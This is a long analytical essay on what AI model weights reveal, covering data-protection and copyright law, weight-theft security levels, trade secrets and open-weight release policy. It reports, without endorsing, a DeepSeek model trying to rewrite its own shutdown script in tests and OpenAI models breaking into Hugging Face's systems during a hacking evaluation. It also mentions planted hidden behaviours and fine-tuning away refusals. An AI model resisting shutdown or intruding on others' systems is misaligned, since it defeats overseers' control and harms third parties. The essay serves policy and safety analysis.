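If a person's data are in the weights and that person has a right to erasure, a filter that stops the model from revealing the data still leaves them in the file. When users can reach the model only through an interface, a reliable filter may still make extraction unlikely enough in practice. But anyone who holds an open-weight model can remove the filter, or try to reverse unlearning by further training, as Deeb and Roger did. If that takes a few hours on rented hardware, an authority could reasonably treat it as a means someone is likely to use.

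Retraining from scratch without the person's data would work, but it would be extremely expensive to do for each request. The EDPB says that where a developer has processed data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission used this remedy on a smaller scale in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

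### New tools and an unchanged file

Better interpretability tools can change the legal position of a model's weights even if nobody has altered them, but the effect depends on the legal test. In Munich and London, the test is whether the weights contain, or have ever contained, a copy, so a new tool could only reveal what was already true. If a tool showed in 2028 that a model released in 2025 contained a song, the model would have contained it all along, and earlier judgments would have been made without that evidence.

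*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. In June 2025, the judge found that nobody could currently use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books, because even an expert's adversarial prompts had produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks. By Cooper and colleagues' later count, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The count includes passages the model would practically never output, so it doesn't contradict the judge's finding, but it is much stronger evidence about the weights than the expert's results.

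Under Lemley and Cooper's test, a model's weights count as a copy of a work only if people can extract the work easily. A better search method could therefore turn the weights into a copy even if the file stays the same. Lemley and Cooper think it likely that later methods will extract more than today's can.

The GDPR is the most sensitive to better tools, because its test refers directly to the available technology. Suppose that extracting a person's address from a model costs €100,000 in 2026 and nobody has a reason to spend that much. An authority might treat the model as anonymous. If a new tool cuts the cost to €10 in 2028, the probability of extraction may no longer be insignificant, and a company that still stores the weights could have new duties. A developer who calls a model anonymous would therefore need to repeat the extraction tests as tools improve.

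Retraining also complicates the question, because it changes the weights at issue. Lemley and Cooper cite research in which fine-tuning a model on some books made it reproduce other copyrighted books from its original training. The fine-tuning hadn't supplied that text, so the original weights must have held it. A developer could still object that the original model wouldn't have produced the text in ordinary use. That objection matters under a test based on easy extraction, but much less under the Munich court's test, which relies on full access to the weights.

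None of these decisions depended on a tool that reads activations or weights. For now, a court's expert with access to the weights could usually learn more by running the model than by using such a tool. In a dispute like GEMA's, the expert could directly calculate the probability that the model produces the disputed passage, instead of entering the same prompt 176 times.

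## What a thief of weights obtains

A thief can keep a model's weights indefinitely, whereas a court can order its expert to delete them when the case is over. The usual argument for guarding weights is that someone who steals a model can run it and get its abilities without paying to train it. That argument doesn't depend on whether the thief can interpret the weights.

### Abilities without the training bill

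*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, argues that training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing and data, as well as improved training methods, while a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. No company would be monitoring or restricting what the thief did with the model.

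RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a company's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers also defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

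| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs for sensitive files |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also the company's own staff | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
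| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state infrastructure, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a company guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but leaves a spare on a less secure server, a thief can take the spare.

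The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the report, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level.

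### A draft standard for level 5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the first standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

Under the draft, a company would keep its most capable models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks each inside a single facility. Shielding blocks radio signals, and at least two cleared people must be present at all times. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, happens inside the enclave, where researchers can't write and try out code interactively.

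Hardware also caps how much data can leave an enclave per second, so that even a thief who gets past every other defence can't take the whole file in a reasonable time. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the cap. At one megabit per second, copying a model with a trillion weights (2 TB at 16 bits each) would take about 185 days, while copying a 500 KB summary of what someone had learned from those weights would take four seconds.

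Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. The cap protects the model's abilities well, since a thief needs all or nearly all of the file to run the model. But it does little to protect a password, a customer's record or a short description of a training method, which an insider could find with an interpretability tool and memorise. The draft also calls for monitoring of outgoing data, which might catch someone who sent the information out electronically. An insider who can prompt the model can already try to extract such information, so interpretability would make an existing weakness worse.

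### What reading would add

A thief can run and retrain a stolen model, so better interpretability tools matter only for information that running and retraining it don't reveal. The table rates the evidence for what a thief might learn. "Demonstrated" means someone has recovered this kind of information from a full-size language model. "Plausible" means recovery has worked only in small or artificial cases, or depends on an unconfirmed assumption. "Unsupported" means we can conclude almost nothing about full-size models from the evidence.

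| Information | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of the layers | Demonstrated | The sizes of the matrices in the file show this directly |
| Long texts that the model has memorised | Demonstrated | Cooper and colleagues got a near-exact copy of a *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B by running it |
| Confidential text that appears once or twice | Plausible | Researchers recovered names and figures from models fine-tuned on repetitive documents |
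| Subject of narrow fine-tuning | Demonstrated | Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model reveals it |
| Proportions of subjects in the pretraining data | Unsupported | Researchers have estimated proportions only for the fine-tuning of small models |
| Hidden behaviours | Plausible | An AI agent identified planted behaviours in up to 59% of attempts |
| Training methods, worked out from the numbers | Unsupported | The only evidence comes from tiny networks |
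| Training methods, from memorised internal code | Plausible | This depends on what the company used as training data |

The demonstrated results needed little or no interpretability, because the researchers mostly ran the models and looked at outputs or probabilities. A thief would learn more by also stealing the base model or an earlier saved version for comparison, so a company needs to guard those as carefully as the finished model.

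Knowledge of hidden behaviours could help a thief in two ways. A thief who plans to use the model would want to find and remove any behaviour that works against them. A thief could also search the stolen copy for weaknesses in private, then exploit them in the company's public service, which would probably have the same weaknesses.

The developer's methods could be worth more than the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, points out that stolen weights provide one working model, while a stolen training method could improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief would still need the computing power, data and engineers to use the method. A footnote adds that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but gives no example. Ahmed's experiment comes closest to one, but telling from a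 tiny classifier's weights that its training stopped early is very far from recovering the training method of a commercial language model.

A model could reveal its developer's methods more directly if the developer had trained it on internal code. A training script usually exists in many versions, and a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. Some methods also take very few words to describe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that even the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief can check an extracted method by training a small model.

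Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include controls on the use of secret methods as training data in their level 2 measures. They also report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried that internal coding assistants might reveal methods to colleagues who aren't supposed to know them. If a model learned those methods in training, a stolen copy would contain them too. This isn't evidence that any particular company's model contains its own training recipe.

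### What the security frameworks count as a loss

RAND's 2024 report is about losing control of a model's abilities. It calls the confidentiality of training data and source code important but leaves both outside its scope. Thiergart and colleagues say level 5 should protect the most capable models, research and software that would help a rival build similar ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. They include inputs because an attacker could use them to plant faults, and outputs because a rival could use them to imitate the model. Neither framework treats information read out of the weights as a separate loss.

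Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal methods, most of which can also be used to steal weights. In their framework, a company that wants to protect its methods must first protect its weights adequately and then add further measures. But they exclude raw datasets from the information they set out to protect, so none of the three frameworks counts a customer's record that a model has memorised as a separate loss.

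This omission matters little for a model that already has the strongest protection, because preventing the theft of the file prevents every loss that would follow. It matters more when a company decides which models to protect. Thiergart and colleagues reserve level 5 for models above a capability threshold, and RAND's case for guarding weights also rests mainly on what a model can do. On that basis, a modest model that a hospital had fine-tuned on patient records would get little protection, even though its weights might be more sensitive than those of a much stronger model trained on public text.

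European data protection law may fill part of this gap. If an authority considers the hospital's weights personal data, stealing them is a data breach, which the hospital would normally have to report within 72 hours.

### A stolen file can wait

A company can't make a stolen weights file useless by changing it, as it can with a stolen password. The thief can store the file and try each new tool as it appears. Security engineers already plan for a similar problem with encrypted messages, which a spy can record now and decrypt years later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures for level 4 include post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

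Let *T* be the year of the theft, *R* the year when a tool can first read a particular piece of information, and *E* the year when that information stops being sensitive. The information is then exposed for

*E* − max(*T*, *R*) years,

or not at all if the result is negative.

Suppose a drug company fine-tunes a model on its internal records in 2026, and someone steals the weights in 2027. Each record appears only once in the training data, and no method available in 2027 can recover it, but a new tool can in 2032. By then the company's 2027 price list is worthless, and the formula for its new drug has been public since a 2030 patent application. But a trial participant's medical history might stay sensitive until 2085, which would leave it exposed for 53 years.

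If the theft had happened in 2031, the history would still be exposed for 53 years, because the thief would have to wait for the tool either way. But the four extra years would make a great difference for the model's abilities. Security that only delays a theft can therefore protect abilities quite well but do almost nothing for long-lived records. The drug company would also have to guard its own copies until 2085, long after it had stopped using the model, or delete them all.

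A company can't change a stolen copy of its model, so the most reliable protections are those applied before or during training. The company can leave medical histories out of the training data or use differentially private training, whose guarantee also holds against future tools.

The argument from time applies only to information the weights still contain, and the company couldn't tell from a failed extraction in 2027 whether the weights contain the participant's history.

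### Old models and old secrets

Hardly anyone will want to run a ten-year-old model for its abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model four years later takes one sixty-fourth of the original computing. If costs fell in proportion, GPT-4's $78 million training cost would shrink to about $1.2 million, even without cheaper chips.

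Training methods lose value too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that how long a method stays valuable depends on how soon a better one replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it independently. Some give a company an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. If a thief needs ten years to work out a method from the weights, it will probably be common knowledge or obsolete by then.

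Progress in AI doesn't make a medical history or the name of a police informant any less sensitive, so ten years after a theft, the private information in a stolen model may be worth more to the thief than the model's capabilities. The company can make some of that information useless, for instance by changing every password that appeared in the training data, but it can't change a patient's medical history.

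### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects the company that owns the information, not the people whose records a model may have memorised. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two main conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. An EU directive from the same year sets similar conditions.

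The weights of a closed model can meet both conditions. "Reasonable measures" need not be perfect, so a company doesn't lose protection just because a thief succeeded. It can sue the thief and anyone who acquires the file knowing, or having reason to know, that it was stolen. A company that had left the weights on an open server would have a much weaker case.

Publication usually ends trade secret protection for the weights. If a thief posts them online and enough people copy them, the weights are no longer secret. The thief may still owe damages, but the company may be unable to stop people who had no part in the theft from using the weights. A company that publishes its own weights also gives up their secrecy, although the methods used to produce them can remain secret if nobody can readily work them out from the file.

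The US Act treats reverse engineering, meaning working out how something was made by studying it, as a proper means of discovery. Someone who had lawfully downloaded the weights could therefore work out a training method from them without violating the Act, although the model's licence might forbid it. A thief couldn't use this defence because they obtained the file improperly. If a new interpretability tool made the method easy for any downloader to find, the company could lose its trade secret even if nobody had broken the law.

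The Act is also poorly suited to stolen weights that a thief can learn more from years later. A company must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it, and continuing misuse counts as a single claim. If a company discovered a theft in 2027 but did not sue, and the thief first extracted a valuable method from the weights in 2032, the company might have no claim left under the Act.

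### Two slowdowns in 2026

Two leading developers slowed their training in 2026, citing different security concerns. OpenAI announced its slowdown on 18 August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. The first is that in July, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second is preliminary evidence that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own safety framework.

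Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials and that the company was overhauling its research and training systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, while smaller runs continued. Both of OpenAI's reasons for slowing training concern what its models could do to other people's computers, not what someone could learn from the models' weights.

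On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the delay was primarily to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei adds that no security incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

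Amodei's reason for guarding weights fits the usual case, and he doesn't tie it to interpretability. He does say developers benefit from looking inside models, because it helps determine whether they lose control of them.

He calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, stolen weights would usually save a Chinese competitor a year at most, which supports the view that stolen abilities lose their value quickly. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

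Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law could make better weight security a condition of training the strongest models. But like the security frameworks, it would not cover the hospital's modest model, which would fall below any capability threshold.

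## Deciding whether to publish weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them the same access a thief would get by stealing them. If the developer offers the model only as a service, it can close a user's account, block a type of request or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The filters that screen a service's inputs and outputs run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. The developer also can't see what people do with the weights they download.

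Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes release as a gradient from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download. A company can reverse most steps, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Before publishing weights, it therefore has to consider what people could recover from them with later tools as well as with today's.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

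On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing serious risks. DeepSeek offers its models through a website and a programming interface, and also publishes weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. The policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

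The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control (where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model). In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
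|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

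DeepSeek rates each area separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores would still be L3 for cyberattacks if it matched the best closed models at hacking.

The lenient treatment of L1 makes sense if the aim is to limit what publication adds to existing risks, since anyone planning an attack can already download a stronger model. But the tier boundaries change whenever another company publishes the weights of a better model. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65, which makes it L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis, although it is just as good at hacking as before. One careless publisher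 could weaken the requirements for every developer that used this system.

### Testing without the filters

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, lists three questions DeepSeek asks before releasing a model through either channel: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it also repeats the tests with its service's filters switched off.

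About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, an outside AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them. Testing only the hosted service would have understated how often a downloaded copy without the filters does this by a factor of more than three.

Switching off the filters still doesn't reproduce everything a downloader can do. DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive people and one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose users can't change the weights, but much less useful for a published one, because a downloader can train it to stop refusing. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions testing a model after hostile fine-tuning. Such tests are feasible, since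 O'Brien and colleagues ran them on their filtered models.

If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability would help only if retraining could not restore it, which is difficult to achieve in a finished model.

The ethics committee has at least seven members. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports. The teams that test models must be independent of the teams that release them. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's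 safety margin. Each model's published description will have to list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model, but outsiders may be unable to tell how large the margin was. It is also unclear, as 刘 points out, whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

### What release tests leave out

The press accounts don't describe any test of what someone could extract from the weights, such as memorised customer records or the subject of confidential fine-tuning. DeepSeek's four risk areas all concern what a model might do or what people might do with it.

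Other developers' stated criteria have the same gap. Anthropic wants developers to test capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from more than 200 companies and other organisations, calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms" but proposes no threshold for withholding a model. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the letter mentions recovering training data. Google tested VaultGemma for memorised text, so a developer can run this kind of check on a model it publishes.

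DeepSeek couldn't cover private training data by adding a fifth risk area to its tiers, because the tiers depend on comparisons with other models. A model's hacking ability is less of a concern if a public model is already better at hacking. But publishing weights that contain a patient's diagnosis can expose the patient no matter what other models are public, unless one of them already reveals the same diagnosis. A developer therefore has to check each model against that model's training data.

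### The argument over open weights

The letter was a response to events in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign. OpenAI signed, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies favoured more scrutiny.

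The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models are also dangerous, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If the weights are public, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders against cyberattacks also need models as capable as the attackers'.

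Much of the research on what weights reveal supports the point about inspection, because outsiders did it on weights that Meta, Google and other companies had published and couldn't have done it through an ordinary chat interface.

The claim about safeguards is weaker. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a published model, the developer can release a corrected version, but it can't correct the copies that people already have. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file. What researchers learn by inspecting a published model therefore improves the safety of the developer's next model more than that of the one they inspected.

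In Anthropic's reply, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model. He instead wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

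He disagrees with the letter about whether access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions, and thinks some methods, including modular training, may make open models safer. Testing alone won't settle the argument, because a test of what a model knows about viruses can't measure how long a country would need to distribute a vaccine.

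Both sides have commercial interests. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. But the letter's signatories include companies that sell chips and cloud computing, or that build products on free models, all of which benefit when more people run open weights.

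The disagreement is narrower than whether to ban open models. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. DeepSeek's position is similar. It favours publication in general but restricts models that match the best closed ones. The evidence on inspection doesn't settle whether DeepSeek is right to withhold such a model, because researchers can inspect a model without its weights being published.

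### What export controls can reach

Governments can use export controls to limit who gets a model, but mostly before it is published. The earliest thing they can control is chips. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so restricting chip sales limits even developers beyond the reach of American law.

The next point at which rules can apply is when the weights are finished and the developer still controls the file. In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, even if their training had used more than 10²⁶ calculations.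 This reasoning is the same as in DeepSeek's L1 and has the same weakness. In May 2025, the department said it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

The department went further in one respect on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Those customers had never received the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls it novel for the department to claim that providing access to a model is an export.

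That interpretation could affect supervised research. If letting a foreign customer chat with a model is an export, letting a foreign researcher read its activations presumably is too. A developer might then need a licence before inviting some of the best-qualified people to inspect its model.

Once weights are published, the government can no longer control who has them. It can still restrict the chips that people need to run a large model, or penalise the company that published it. Khawam argues that export controls can work only if they are applied at the right points of control. Requiring publishers to check every downloader's identity would end open access but do little about domestic misuse, according to Just Security. A later article in Just Security warns that stopping American developers from publishing weights would probably lead users to adopt Chinese models instead.

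In late July 2026, the administration was still considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Neither the 2025 rule nor the June directive prohibited an American company from publishing its weights. The 2025 rule, like the security frameworks, would not have covered a small model containing many private records.

### One release decision

Suppose an insurance company has trained a base model with 8 billion weights on public text, then fine-tuned it on 50,000 confidential letters about claims so that it can draft replies. Patient groups want to know whether the model treats some claimants unfairly, and the company is considering publishing the weights. The model is very poor at hacking and biology, so it would be L1 in all four of DeepSeek's risk areas, and DeepSeek's standard procedures would probably allow its release.

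**Publishing both models** would let anyone subtract one set of weights from the other. The letters are all on one subject, like the narrow training data Minder and colleagues used, so the subject would probably be easy to identify. Contrastive Decoding Diffing might also recover details that recur in the letters, such as a secret limit on settlements or the name of a manager who signed thousands of them. There is much less evidence that anyone could recover a diagnosis that appears in only one letter. In return, outsiders could investigate what the fine-tuning had changed, such as whether the model had learned to make lower offers to older claimants.

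**Publishing only the fine-tuned model** would make the letters harder to recover. Outsiders could test the model's behaviour and read its activations, but would have no base model to compare it with. They could still prompt it with the marker that opens a user's turn and see whether it produced something like a claimant's letter. Anyone who already had a letter could check whether the model had memorised it.

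This protection lasts only while the base model stays private. If the company publishes the base model two years later, anyone who kept the fine-tuned weights can compare the two. Many companies start from a public model such as Llama, and in that case anyone can make the comparison as soon as the fine-tuned weights are published.

**Publishing only the base model** would reveal nothing about the letters, because the base model never trained on them. Patient groups would also learn very little from it, because claimants deal with the fine-tuned model. But a downloader could calculate the base model's output probabilities and compare them with any that the company's service returned for the fine-tuned model. Even the probabilities of the five most likely tokens might be enough for Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which ignores unlikely tokens. The comparison would be much harder if the service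 returned only text.

**Supervised white-box access** would let chosen researchers study both models on the company's computers. They could read activations, compare weights and fine-tune copies, but they couldn't take the files away. The Next Web describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as letting vetted organisations use its models to find security flaws without receiving the weights. That is less access, because using a model doesn't in itself let anyone read its activations.

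The company could also show these researchers the letters. If an activation oracle suggested that the model was using claimants' ages, the researchers could look for the cause in the training data, which a downloader couldn't do. But the company would choose the researchers and might try to suppress an embarrassing result. To address this, it could let an independent body choose them and agree in advance that they may publish their findings once someone has checked the findings for claimants' details. The researchers might still remember a claimant's diagnosis, so they would need the same duty of confidentiality as the company's staff.

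| Choice | What outsiders could learn about the letters | What outsiders could check | Can the company end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both models | The subject, probably some repeated details, possibly more with later tools | Both models and the effect of fine-tuning, with any tool and for as long as they like | No |
| Publish the fine-tuned model | Less, unless the base model becomes available | The model that claimants deal with, but not easily what fine-tuning changed | No |
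| Publish the base model | Nothing from the file itself | Only the general model | No |
| Supervised access to both | Whatever the chosen researchers see, including the letters if the company allows it | Both models, with the training data as a check, but for a limited time | Yes, though the researchers keep what they have learned |

Because the company has all the letters, it can run a test before publication that most downloaders can't. It can prompt the fine-tuned model with the start of each letter and calculate the probability the model assigns to the private details that follow. It also needs to test similar letters that it left out of the training, to see how often the model assigns a high probability to such details by coincidence.

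The control group has to be large. Suppose 40 of the 50,000 training letters reach the threshold for extraction, and none of 1,000 control letters do. The true rate of coincidences could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 150 letters in 50,000, so all 40 might be coincidences. If none of 10,000 control letters reached the threshold, the limit would fall to about 0.03%, or 15 letters, and the model would probably have memorised at least 25 of the 40.

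Even a result of zero wouldn't prove that the weights contain none of the letters. The company may be legally responsible for distributing any personal data or copyrighted text in the weights.

The best choice for this company is to give independent researchers supervised access to both models and, if it wants to contribute something to the public, to publish the base model. The patient groups are asking how one company treats its claimants, and a few researchers who can read the letters are better placed to answer that than thousands of people who download the weights without the letters.

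If the company later wants to publish the fine-tuned model too, it should fine-tune the base model again on letters in which invented names, illnesses and sums of money replace the real ones. Differentially private fine-tuning would add protection for any real details left in the letters. The privacy guarantee would have to apply to each claimant rather than each letter, because someone with a long illness may have written twenty letters.

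## Who benefits when weights can be read

The patient groups in the insurance example would be looking for unfair treatment, but the same tools would work equally well for someone looking for a claimant's diagnosis. Who benefits from better tools depends on who uses them and whether that person could have done just as well by running or retraining the model.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Most of what a holder can recover from a language model was in its training data, so somebody already knew it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program's activations nevertheless contain many chess concepts that people already knew.

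Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players didn't already have:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for the simplest direction *v* in the activations that separated the two, by minimising ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)
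3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the idea from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained. The method produces directions without explaining them, so the researchers presented each idea as a set of puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried some puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

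| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3, and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move left Black's king vulnerable, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

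The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. When the researchers taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero, each concept's examples worked much better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, who may have improved partly because the first round taught them to look for strange moves. But the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

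The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's analysis of each position, which anyone running the program can get. Reading the activations added a way to choose which positions to group for study.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, which *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes as proprietary. A classifier that uses the model's activations can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in a blood sample. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* investigates how the classifier does this.

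Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to show that the activations record the length of each fragment and its methylation (chemical tags that affect which genes are active). It then trained an SAE and found that nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. The data already included fragment lengths, but nobody had systematically tested them as a sign of the disease.

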